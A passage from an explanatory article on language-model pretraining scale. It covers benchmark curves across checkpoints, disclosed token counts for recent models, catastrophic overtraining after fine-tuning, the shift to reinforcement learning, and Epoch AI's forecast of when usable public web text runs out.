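Testing checkpoints from a single run is the way to draw a score curve that uses the least compute, but the curve's shape can mislead. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models trained for exactly 20 and 40 billion. The checkpoints scored lower on both general and mathematics tests. Hoffmann and colleagues had found a penalty for stopping partway in loss, and these results show that it affects scores too.

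The training text can also change partway through a run. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a 7B model whose developers released intermediate checkpoints from a run of about 4.2 trillion tokens. For the first 0.99 trillion tokens, the developers sorted general text from simple to complex vocabulary. In a 7B trial, this ordering improved predictions of code and mathematics but slightly worsened them on general benchmarks. After that stage, the developers raised the shares of code and mathematics and added specialized reasoning text. A bend or jump in a model's score curve may therefore come from the choice and order of training text rather than the number of tokens.

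Even within one run, scores on different benchmarks can follow different curves. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) tracked 12 benchmarks while an already capable model was trained on 10 to 100 billion further tokens. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 75% to 85%, and MMLU scores rose from 68% to 72%. ARC Challenge scores rose only two points, from 64% to 66%. Scores on Minerva Math, another mathematics test, swung between 25% and 35% and ended slightly below where they began. A developer could report log-linear gains, early saturation or no trend from this run, depending on the benchmark they chose.

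*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports similar differences between benchmarks at a later stage of training. Researchers trained a model on 500 billion tokens of selected text and gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning before testing it. Most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, came in the first 100 billion tokens. Scores on a multilingual version kept rising to the end, while scores on Terminal-Bench, a noisier test, peaked at 300 billion.

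A logarithm has not always been the best fit to such runs. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) studied models that continued pretraining on medical text and found that a saturating exponential fit their scores substantially better than a logarithm. This curve closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to its ceiling with each additional billion tokens, so it levels off much more sharply than a power law. The team limited how far the fitted ceiling could lie above the best observed score, so the fit is better evidence of the curve's shape than of how much gain remains. Specialized text may also run out of useful information sooner than a broad corpus.

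*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) measures what several models gained from more text, including Llama 3.1 8B, which had already trained on 15 trillion tokens. It tested them on questions from before and after each model's original text ended, using F1, a score from 0 to 1. Llama gained 0.02 on the later questions and nothing on the earlier ones. OLMo 2 7B, which had trained on about 555 tokens per parameter against Llama's 1,870, gained 0.09 on the later questions and 0.06 on the earlier ones. The paper argues that a model already saturated with text learns less from more. But two 1B models with even higher ratios than Llama's gained 0.07 and 0.05 on the later questions. Gains fall as the ratio rises only if Llama is left out, so tokens per parameter can't be the whole explanation.

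A model's behavior can also change while its scores hold steady. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a small set of tests that separate copying surface patterns from applying a general rule. During pretraining, models switched suddenly and repeatedly between the two while loss and ordinary scores looked stable. Some intermediate checkpoints generalized better than the final one.

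### Hard cases

On a saturated benchmark, the line bends because there are no questions left that the model can still learn to answer. When scores are near 95%, a flat curve is almost no evidence of whether the model is still improving, and a harder test might still show a straight line. But in the Apriel run, ARC Challenge scores were flat at 66%, which left plenty of room to improve, so the limit lay in the model or its pretraining text.

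Wrong answer keys lower the highest score a model can reach. If 6% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model that always finds the true answer scores 94%. At a score of 90%, an S-curve with that ceiling gains less than half as much per doubling as one that can reach 100%. Krajewski and colleagues assume a ceiling of 100% in their main equations but offer a version with a lower one, because several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabeled questions. An analyst who ignores such errors will mistake the early bend for a limit of the model.

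To answer a knowledge question, a model needs text that contains the fact and enough parameters to retain it, which may be why Allen-Zhu's MMLU scores rose so much more with size than with text. Performance on reasoning questions depends more on the kind of text. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4, which consists of general web pages, scores on general questions still rose with compute, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance in every run, up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

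Allen-Zhu found a similar failure on a simple reasoning task. The model was given three people's birth years, told that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and had to combine two of these facts to work out a birth year. Guessing scores 33%. His standard 8B models reached about 50% after 1 trillion tokens, and most of that gain over guessing vanished when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. He recommends putting reasoning examples into pretraining early. For a skill like this, more of the same text may bring almost no improvement, while a different mix could make scores rise again.

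Leaked test questions can keep benchmark scores rising in a straight line after a model's real improvement has slowed or stopped. Suppose a model answers 65% of unseen questions correctly and no longer improves. If the share of test questions it has memorized from its training text grows from zero to 10%, its score rises to 68.5%. Larger collections of web text are more likely to contain copies of a published test, so this false gain can grow with the number of tokens, just as a real one would. The Llama Team kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the text it used in the final phase of pretraining, but that does not remove copies of test questions from ordinary web pages. A better check is to write new questions after the training text was collected and see whether scores on them rise along the same line.

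## What models trained on more than 15 trillion tokens show

Meta's line stops at 15 trillion tokens, but since April 2024 other developers have released more than a dozen models trained on 18 trillion tokens or more. The larger ones outscore Llama 3 by a wide margin. It is unclear how much the extra text contributed, because no developer has published a comparison at this scale that changed only the number of tokens.

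### Disclosed token counts

Most of the largest models are now mixtures of experts. Each layer holds many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters limits how much the model can store, but the computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, so the rule of roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token applies only to those.

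Alibaba reported 18 trillion tokens for its Qwen2.5 models and 36 trillion for Qwen3. Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout and 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion, slightly fewer than Llama 3, and the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion. Moonshot AI used 15.5 trillion for the model in *Kimi K2* (2025). Zhipu AI used 23 trillion for GLM-4.5 and 28.5 trillion for its successor in *GLM-5* (2026), and Xiaomi used 27 trillion for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The ratios in the table are calculated from these figures.

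| Model | Tokens | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15T | 8B | 8B | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18T | 72B | 72B | 250 | 250 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8T | 671B | 37B | 22 | 400 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40T | 109B | 17B | 370 | 2,400 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22T | 400B | 17B | 55 | 1,300 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36T | 8B | 8B | 4,500 | 4,500 |
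| Qwen3 235B | 36T | 235B | 22B | 150 | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5T | 1T | 32B | 16 | 480 |
| GLM-4.5 | 23T | 355B | 32B | 65 | 720 |
| GLM-5 | 28.5T | 744B | 40B | 38 | 710 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 27T | 1.02T | 42B | 26 | 640 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32T | 284B | 13B | 110 | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33T | 1.6T | 49B | 21 | 670 |

The 2022 optimum of 20 tokens per parameter came from dense models, so neither ratio in the table is directly comparable to it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, uses 6 of the 384 routed experts in a layer for each token. An average expert therefore trains on 1/64 of the text, or about 0.5 trillion tokens, while the parameters that process every token train on all 33 trillion.

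These models cover a narrow range of token counts. Going from 15 to 33 trillion tokens is a little over one doubling, and going to 40 trillion is about 1.4 doublings, whereas Meta's own line covered six doublings. The three score curves compared earlier differ by less than a point over the first doubling, so the public results would cover too small a range to tell them apart even if the models were otherwise identical.

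These models also used less pretraining compute than Llama 3 405B. By the same rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter as much as Llama 3 405B, and every other model in the table took less. Developers have tended to use additional text to train larger models. Between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tokens grew 2.2 times and total parameters 2.4 times. Between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, Zhipu AI doubled the total parameters and raised the tokens by only 24%.

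The table leaves out most frontier models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish token counts for their leading models. The European Open Source AI Index found no information on the pretraining data of Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, but leaves the training details to a later technical report.

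### What the counts include

A trillion tokens can be more text for one developer than for another, because their tokenizers split text differently. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, using a custom tokenizer that can merge several words into one token. The paper calculates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers it compares.

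Some token counts include more than text. Meta described Llama 4's training tokens as multimodal, meaning text and images. Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5* has one of the largest disclosed counts, about 48 trillion tokens, but it also accepts images, video and audio, so its count may not be comparable with a text-only one.

Other token totals include text written by models. Alibaba had earlier Qwen models generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code for Qwen3. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 partly on rewritten text. DeepSeek, by contrast, filtered mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data for V4 because it considered them a risk to the model.

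Repeated tokens are harder to identify because developers normally report every token a model processed, including repeats. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, which draws on Epoch AI's records, counts each distinct data point once, so its figures can be lower than a developer's for the same model. DeepSeek described a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens and runs of 32 and 33 trillion, which suggests about one pass. Zhipu AI sampled code according to its quality, which can repeat the best files, and did not report how many distinct tokens the whole run used.

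Token counts also depend on which training stages are included. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, a 3B model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage and another 3.2 trillion in later stages, often called mid-training. That is about 2,700 tokens per parameter for the main stage alone, or about 3,700 for all the stages together. Zhipu AI's figure of 28.5 trillion covers every stage of its base model's training.

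In some runs, each token also gives the model more information. Ordinary pretraining compares a model's prediction with the one token that came next. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's engineers instead used distillation for the first 95% of pretraining, training the model only to match the predictions of a stronger model, Muse Spark. They recorded the 256 highest scores that Muse Spark gave to possible next tokens. The smaller model learns which alternatives were plausible as well as which token occurred, so its token count is not directly comparable with Llama 3's.

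### Why comparing models doesn't isolate the effect of tokens

DeepSeek published the most detailed comparison. It tested the base versions of V4-Flash and V3.2, an updated V3, under the same conditions. V4-Flash, which had trained on about twice as many tokens and had less than half the total parameters, scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks. It scored lower on some tests of code and mathematics, including BigCodeBench (56.8 against 63.9) and MATH (57.4 against 60.5). DeepSeek credited the overall result to better architecture, data quality and training methods. Because it had also changed the attention mechanism, the connections between layers, the optimizer and the corpus, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra tokens.

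The two V4 models come closer to a controlled experiment, though the comparison is of model size, not of the amount of text. They share a corpus and a design and trained on nearly the same number of tokens, but V4-Pro has 5.6 times the total parameters of V4-Flash. V4-Pro scored 92.6 on school mathematics problems, against 90.8 for V4-Flash. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, it scored 55.2 against 30.1. V4-Flash probably recalled fewer rare facts because of its smaller capacity, not a shortage of text, which agrees with Allen-Zhu's results on much smaller models.

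Llama 4 Scout trained on almost twice as many tokens as Llama 4 Maverick but scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In Meta's own tests of the finished models, Scout scored 74.3 and Maverick 80.5. This doesn't show that more text does harm. The two models have the same number of active parameters, but Maverick has almost four times as many in total, and Meta distilled it from a much larger model.

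By contrast, Alibaba reported that Qwen3 base models matched Qwen2.5 base models of nearly twice the size, so an 8B model trained on 36 trillion tokens performed about as well as a 14B model trained on 18 trillion. The Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of how much of this gain the additional text could explain. Doubling the tokens of an 8B model from 18 trillion lowers its predicted loss by 0.014 under the published constants and 0.007 under the revised ones, while going from 8B to 14B parameters lowers it by about 0.03. The additional text would therefore close between a fifth and a half of the gap between the two sizes, and the rest would have to come from better text, architecture or training methods.

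According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Moonshot AI claims that its Kimi K3 model has roughly 2.5 times the overall scaling efficiency of Kimi K2. A developer with that improvement could get better results from the same number of tokens.

The earlier test for a log-linear gain, with copies of one model trained on doubling amounts of text, would isolate the effect of tokens if nothing else changed. A developer would fix one architecture, tokenizer and optimizer, and shuffle one corpus so that every part of it had the same mix. It would then train the copies, say of an 8B model, on 7.5, 15 and 30 trillion tokens without repeats, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. Every copy would get the same post-training. The developer would test each one before and after that stage, on held-out text and on questions written after the corpus was collected. A second set of runs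 at 70B would show whether the gain depends on size. (Separating the contribution of better text from that of better model design takes a different experiment.)

The three 8B runs would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 40% of what Llama 3 70B used, so a large company could do them. Getting precise enough results would be harder. The last doubling is expected to make a difference of 0.007 to 0.015, and unless two runs that differ only in their random starting point agree more closely than that, the developer would need to repeat each run several times.

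### Catastrophic overtraining

The experiment tests the model after post-training because most people never use a base model. Before release, developers fine-tune the base model on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that more pretraining can improve the base model but make the fine-tuned version worse, which they called catastrophic overtraining.

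The team tested three real models whose developers had released checkpoints: OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and the 7B LLM360 Amber. They fine-tuned the checkpoints on instruction-following examples and, separately, on questions about images. For each checkpoint, they picked the learning rate that worked best on the fine-tuning task, then measured performance on that task and on ten general benchmarks.

OLMo-1B kept improving as a base model until its training ended at 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, however, the final model scored up to 3% lower than a 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, which tests responses to instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC. It performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. OLMo-7B showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430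 per parameter.

Checkpoints from one run also differ in their learning rates, so the team trained its own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web pages, and gave each a complete learning-rate schedule. The team then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, and the longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of web text. At first, the base model improved faster than the damage from noise grew, but later the damage grew faster, so the loss after noise fell and then rose with longer training. Fine-tuning produced a similar pattern. Even with the best learning rate for each task, longer pretraining eventually made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting web text for four of six tasks, and worse at the task itself for two.

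The team also derived the effect in a simplified model, a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Let σₙ be the strength of the nth feature, d the number of dimensions and γ² the variance of the noise. Learning that feature changes the expected loss after noise by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

The σₙ² term is the improvement from the new feature, and 2dγ²σₙ is the extra damage from noise. The damage exceeds the improvement once σₙ falls below 2dγ². The model learns features from strongest to weakest, so every later feature also makes the modified model worse. A larger modification raises the threshold, so the modified model starts getting worse earlier.

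Later work mostly confirmed the effect but traced it to the learning rate. The explanation relies on sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss climbs when the parameters move away from where training left them. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a paper from the same Carnegie Mellon group, approximate the damage from fine-tuning as

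damage ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (sharpness in that direction)

Doubling the sharpness of the loss doubles the damage from fine-tuning, and halving the distance the weights move cuts it to a quarter. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) explains why sharpness rises late in pretraining. In simple gradient descent with learning rate η, sharpness climbs to about 2/η and stays near there. Lowering the learning rate, as most runs do near the end, raises that limit. DeepSeek cut V4-Flash's learning rate tenfold near the end of training, which would raise the limit tenfold, although the rule holds only loosely for the optimizers used to train large models.

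Rofin's team tested this on SmolLM3 and the 8B Apertus model, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. Estimated sharpness stayed flat during that period and rose steeply when the rate began to fall. The damage from fine-tuning SmolLM3 jumped at that point too. This suggests that a long run at a constant rate did not by itself make the model fragile. The team acknowledges that its evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

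Its result doesn't rule out a role for the number of tokens. Springer and colleagues reduced the learning rate to zero in all their controlled runs, and sensitivity still rose with tokens. But a longer run with the same shape of schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, so either the extra tokens or the extra low-rate steps could explain the rise.

Several changes to training reduce the damage. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the learning rate constant throughout pretraining for 1B and 8B models. The models could be worse at the end of pretraining but did better after fine-tuning, including when overtrained. Watts and colleagues used an optimizer that favors flatter regions of the loss. In their 60-million-parameter models, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on web text by 0.1 instead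 of 0.5, and the advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens. The method roughly doubles the computation per step, so they also tried it for only 50 billion additional tokens on an OLMo-2-1B model that had already trained on 4 trillion. This reduced the damage from fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a repeat of the OLMo-1B test with pretraining unchanged. Performance degraded less when fine-tuning shifted gradually from pretraining text to instruction examples, or kept some pretraining text throughout.

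An earlier result from another kind of test supports the concern. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tested whether copies of the same checkpoint, fine-tuned with small random differences, ended up as similar models. Longer pretraining made small vision models more stable in this way, but it didn't consistently do so for language models and sometimes made them less stable.

Because of catastrophic overtraining, a better base model may therefore not make a better product, but this is a weaker reason to stop at 15 trillion tokens. The losses in the 1B model were a few percent, the remedies take little compute, and nobody has shown the effect in an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens or more. Qwen3 8B, at 4,500 tokens per parameter, would be an obvious model to test, but the test would need checkpoints from across its pretraining run.

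### GPT-4.5 and the move to reinforcement learning

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, describing it as its largest model and a step forward in scaling up pretraining. It did not disclose the model's size or token count. Karpathy, who had early access, wrote that each increase of 0.5 in OpenAI's version numbers had meant about ten times as much pretraining compute.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 outscored its predecessor, GPT-4o, by 71.4% to 53.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 36.7% to 9.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 79.7% and 87.3%. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, however, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% correctly and o3-mini answered 15%. Larger pretraining had still brought gains, but mostly in abilities that mathematics and coding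 benchmarks don't measure. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service, because the new GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better at much lower cost.

OpenAI trained o3-mini with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, an automatic check or another model scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. At first this used only a small share of the training compute, so increasing it took little extra compute. If pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 9 units, while doubling the pretraining text adds 100. OpenAI said it used ten times as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's. In July 2025, xAI said Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pretraining.

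Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less total training compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that OpenAI could make faster progress by scaling up reinforcement learning on a smaller model than by pretraining a larger one. It expected this to be temporary, because once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase would greatly raise the total. If this is right, additional compute was better spent on reinforcement learning at the time, which doesn't show that more pretraining text had stopped helping. The estimate relies on indirect evidence because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

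### What researchers at the laboratories have said

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining in its current form would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

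Others disagreed. In the same month, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 3's progress to better pretraining and post-training, and wrote that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the idea that scaling was over and saw plenty of room for improvement in pretraining. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that pretraining was still bringing gains and that reinforcement learning now scaled similarly.

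These statements conflict less than they seem to, because better filtering, a better architecture and a larger model all improve pretraining without any new text. Sebastian Borgeaud, who led pretraining for Gemini 3 and was a main author on the Chinchilla paper, said in late 2025 that the field was moving from effectively unlimited data to limited data. He still expected progress from research into how to learn more from the available text. Daniel Selsam, who worked on GPT-4.5, had said in April 2025 that compute was growing faster than data, so OpenAI needed methods for learning more from each token.

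None of these researchers published a measurement, and all of them have a stake in the answer. Companies raising money for data centers benefit if scaling continues, and Sutskever's company benefits if research matters more than scale. The researchers' agreement on the shortage of text is more informative than their disagreement about pretraining, because Borgeaud and Selsam both had reasons to present the outlook for their own work favorably.

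### What rising scores can show

The rapid rise in benchmark scores since 2024 does not prove that Meta's line continued, because most of the headline scores belong to finished models. Since Llama 3, developers have changed these models by training them with reinforcement learning, distilling them from stronger models, and letting them generate long chains of reasoning before answering. The last change raises scores without further training. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash, with its parameters and pretraining unchanged, could match V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it was allowed to generate more reasoning text.

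Scores would therefore probably have risen whether or not more pretraining text was still helping. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a rise was 95% if the text was helping and 85% if it was not. A reader who began with even odds that the text was helping would, after seeing a rise, increase that estimate only to 53%. Base-model scores are better evidence, especially on factual questions answered without a search tool, because reinforcement learning on mathematics and code adds few new facts. But these scores also depend on model size and the choice of text, as the two V4 models show.

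## How much public text exists, and when training would use it all

The largest disclosed text-only corpora hold 30 to 40 trillion tokens, little more than double Llama 3's. Whether Meta's trend can continue for several more doublings depends on how much human-written text is left. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) estimates this amount. The figures below come from the 2024 version.

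The team distinguished the stock of public text from the effective stock. The stock is the number of tokens in all the public text that people have written. The effective stock leaves out text too poor to train on, then multiplies what remains because a model can usefully train on the same text more than once. The team used the effective stock to forecast when text would run out.

### Counting the web through Google

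The calculation covers the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list:

stock = number of pages × bytes of plain text per page × tokens per byte

Google does not publish a reliable page count, so the team inferred one with a method that van den Bosch and colleagues published in 2016. The team measured how common each of 100 words is in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and recorded how many results Google reported for each word. If a word occurs in 1% of the sample's pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The 100 estimates had a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

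The other two inputs are less uncertain. Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages that most open training sets draw on, had about 6,100 bytes of plain text per page in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, and the team used 7,000. A token takes about four bytes. Multiplying 250 billion pages by 7,000 bytes and a quarter of a token per byte gives about 440 trillion tokens. The team got 510 trillion because it simulated the full range of each input instead of multiplying the central values, and some of the ranges leave more room for a higher total than a lower one. For example, a token might take as few as two bytes but no more than five.

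The same arithmetic reproduces the estimate for Common Crawl. The archive holds 75 billion distinct web addresses, and at 7,000 bytes per page that comes to about 130 trillion tokens.

The team estimated the size of the whole web from its users instead of its pages. Based on user statistics from large platforms, it estimated that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. It then assumed that each user had always written at the same rate and added up all the years since the internet began. The total is 3,100 trillion tokens, or roughly ten years of uploads at the 2024 rate. It includes text behind logins, so the team treats it as an upper bound on the indexed web.

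| Stock | Central estimate | 95% range | 10% to 40% of the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130T | 100T to 260T | 13T to 52T |
| Indexed web | 510T | 130T to 2,100T | 51T to 204T |
| Whole web, including private text | 3,100T | 1,900T to 5,200T | 310T to 1,240T |

The last column applies the quality adjustment explained below. This adjustment is probably too generous for the whole web, because the team expects social media text to be worse than ordinary web pages.

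The range for the indexed web spans a factor of 16, mostly because of the page count. Google's programming interface, which the team used, reports about twice as many results for a word as its ordinary search page does, and the lower numbers would make the stock about half as large. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but one survey put the English share of the web at around 20%. If the survey is right and the crawl is missing pages in other languages, the stock could be up to 2.25 times larger. The published calculation has no separate step for removing copies, so it relies on Google's index not listing the same text many times.

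### How fast the web grows

The stock of public text grows slowly compared with developers' demand for it. One estimate puts the growth of the indexed web at 0% to 10% a year, a wide range because several indicators disagreed. Google's index had stayed about the same size for a decade, while the number of internet users was growing by 2% to 4% a year. One explanation is that old pages disappear almost as fast as new ones appear, since 2% to 16% of links stop working each year. Google may also keep its index at a fixed size for engineering or cost reasons, in which case the index is a poor guide to the web's growth.

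Growing 5% a year, the indexed web gains about 25 trillion tokens annually. Perhaps 3 to 10 trillion of those would be good enough for training, which is less than Llama 3's corpus. If the stock of text grew 20% a year for a decade instead of 10%, it would end up about 2.5 times larger, but the amount of text that developers use grows by that factor in about one year.

Paying people to write would not help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as much text as Common Crawl contains. The team estimated that the wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

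### From raw text to usable text

Based on two filtering experiments, the team assumed that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text can be used for training without a significant loss of performance. It then multiplied the result by up to 5 to account for training on the same text repeatedly. This factor relied on a study that estimated repeated passes could be worth at most 3 to 15 times the original text. The team ruled out 15 because it would take an inefficient number of passes.

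Keeping 20% of the text and counting each token four times turns 510 trillion tokens into about 410 trillion. This is close to the paper's figure of 400 trillion for the effective stock in 2028, when training would catch up with it. A summary with the same title by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Some of the gap between 300 and 400 trillion may be growth in the stock by 2028, but rounding of very uncertain numbers could explain it just as well.

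The two adjustments almost cancel, so the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens is close to the raw stock of 510 trillion. On these assumptions, though, about 80% of the indexed web is unusable. The unique, usable part is 10% to 40% of the raw total, or roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens, and repetition supplies the rest of the effective stock.

Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 would therefore be between 18% and 72% of the unique usable text on the indexed web. The true share is lower, because Alibaba's total includes text written by models. Common Crawl would supply 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens, so the largest corpora are already about as big as the usable part of that archive. A developer who wants more text has to crawl pages that Common Crawl lacks, accept lower-quality text, repeat text already in the corpus, or generate new text.

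Training on the remaining unique text would improve a model of Llama 3 8B's size only slightly. Going from 15 trillion tokens to between 50 and 200 trillion lowers the Chinchilla law's predicted loss by 0.024 to 0.043 under the published constants, and by 0.011 to 0.019 under the revised ones. The stock of text matters much more to developers who train larger models.

### How fast training uses text

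Villalobos's team projected demand for training text in two ways. The first was to extend the historical trend by fitting a line to the logarithm of dataset size for about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Datasets had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95% range of about 1.9 to 3.0. The largest datasets in early 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, so at that rate a training run would use 400 trillion about four years later.

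The other projection started from compute. It combines the training cost of a dense model, C = 6 × N × D, with the Chinchilla ratio, N = D/20. Substituting the second equation into the first gives C = 6D²/20, and solving for D gives

D = √(20C/6)

The formula has a square root because a developer with more compute increases both model size and training text. A hundred times the compute allows ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula gives about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. At 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, it gives about 20 trillion parameters and 410 trillion tokens, so a single optimal run would need the whole effective stock.

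Under this rule, if training compute grows four- or fivefold a year, the optimal number of tokens grows by a factor of 2.0 to 2.2 a year, slightly less than the historical 2.4. The team combined the rule with an earlier projection of the largest training runs, which accounts for limits on chips, electricity and money. The resulting projection closely matches the extrapolated historical trend until about 2030, then slows down. The final forecast gives the two equal weight.

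The answer depends on which estimate of the optimal token count one accepts. The Llama Team's fit, extended to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, gives an optimum of about 750 trillion tokens. The optimum reaches 400 trillion at about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, training runs would reach that level about nine months before they reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But this extrapolates the fit even further beyond Meta's experiments than the 405B run did.

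### The forecast

Based on supply and demand together, the team's median year for a training run that uses the entire effective stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

Using all the text here means training one run on 400 trillion tokens, including repeats, or about four passes through the usable web. A run would complete its first full pass earlier, in roughly 2026 or 2027 on the paper's assumptions. Training sets that grow by a factor of 2.4 a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would reach 50 trillion in less than two years and 200 trillion in about three and a half.

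The date when training would use all public text depends only weakly on how much text exists. Demand grows exponentially, so doubling the stock postpones the date by about nine months, and the tenfold range from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens shifts it by about two and a half years. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how fast developers will keep enlarging their datasets, which more careful counts of web pages would do little to resolve.

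Developers would use up the stock sooner if they overtrained their models. At five times the optimal ratio, or 100 tokens per parameter, the same compute covers √5, or about 2.2, times as many tokens. That is about a year of growth, so the stock would run out in 2027, in a run of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁸. In the summary's projection, 100-fold overtraining would use up the stock in 2025.

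The team based the fivefold case on an economic model of a company that sells access to a language model and splits its compute between training and answering users. In it, r measures how strongly demand rises as the language model's loss falls, and h measures how strongly demand falls as the price rises. More training is profitable only if r is at least about 7, because the loss of a compute-optimal model shrinks only as compute to the power 0.15. With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the most profitable policy is close to the Chinchilla ratio. With h = 2, it is about fivefold overtraining, and with r = 10 and h = 2.4 it is about 100-fold at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The team had no measurements of r or h for real products, so the fivefold figure is only a plausible case.

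Models could keep improving after a training run had used all the text, because a developer could hold the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and keep adding parameters. The Chinchilla law, with its revised constants, predicts that this would improve a model as much as using up to 100 times more compute optimally with unlimited text. Reaching that gain would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and improvement would slow and then level off after three to six years.

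### The forecast against later training runs

The forecast that training sets grow 2.4 times a year can be partly tested against two and a half years of disclosures. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, that rate predicts 36 trillion in April 2025 and 86 trillion in April 2026. Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens, on April 29, 2025. Since then, the largest text-only counts have hardly changed. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for its largest V4 model in 2026. Xiaomi reported a higher count for MiMo V2.5, but it may include more than text. Using the forecast's own starting figure of 10 trillion still gives about 58 trillion for 2026.

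The square-root rule does worse. The compute and token figures in the table come from Epoch AI's list of training datasets, except for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose compute is calculated from its published size and token count.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens predicted by the rule | Tokens used | Used ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11T | 16T | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.4T | 15T | 4.4 |
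| Qwen3 235B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.0T | 36T | 9 |
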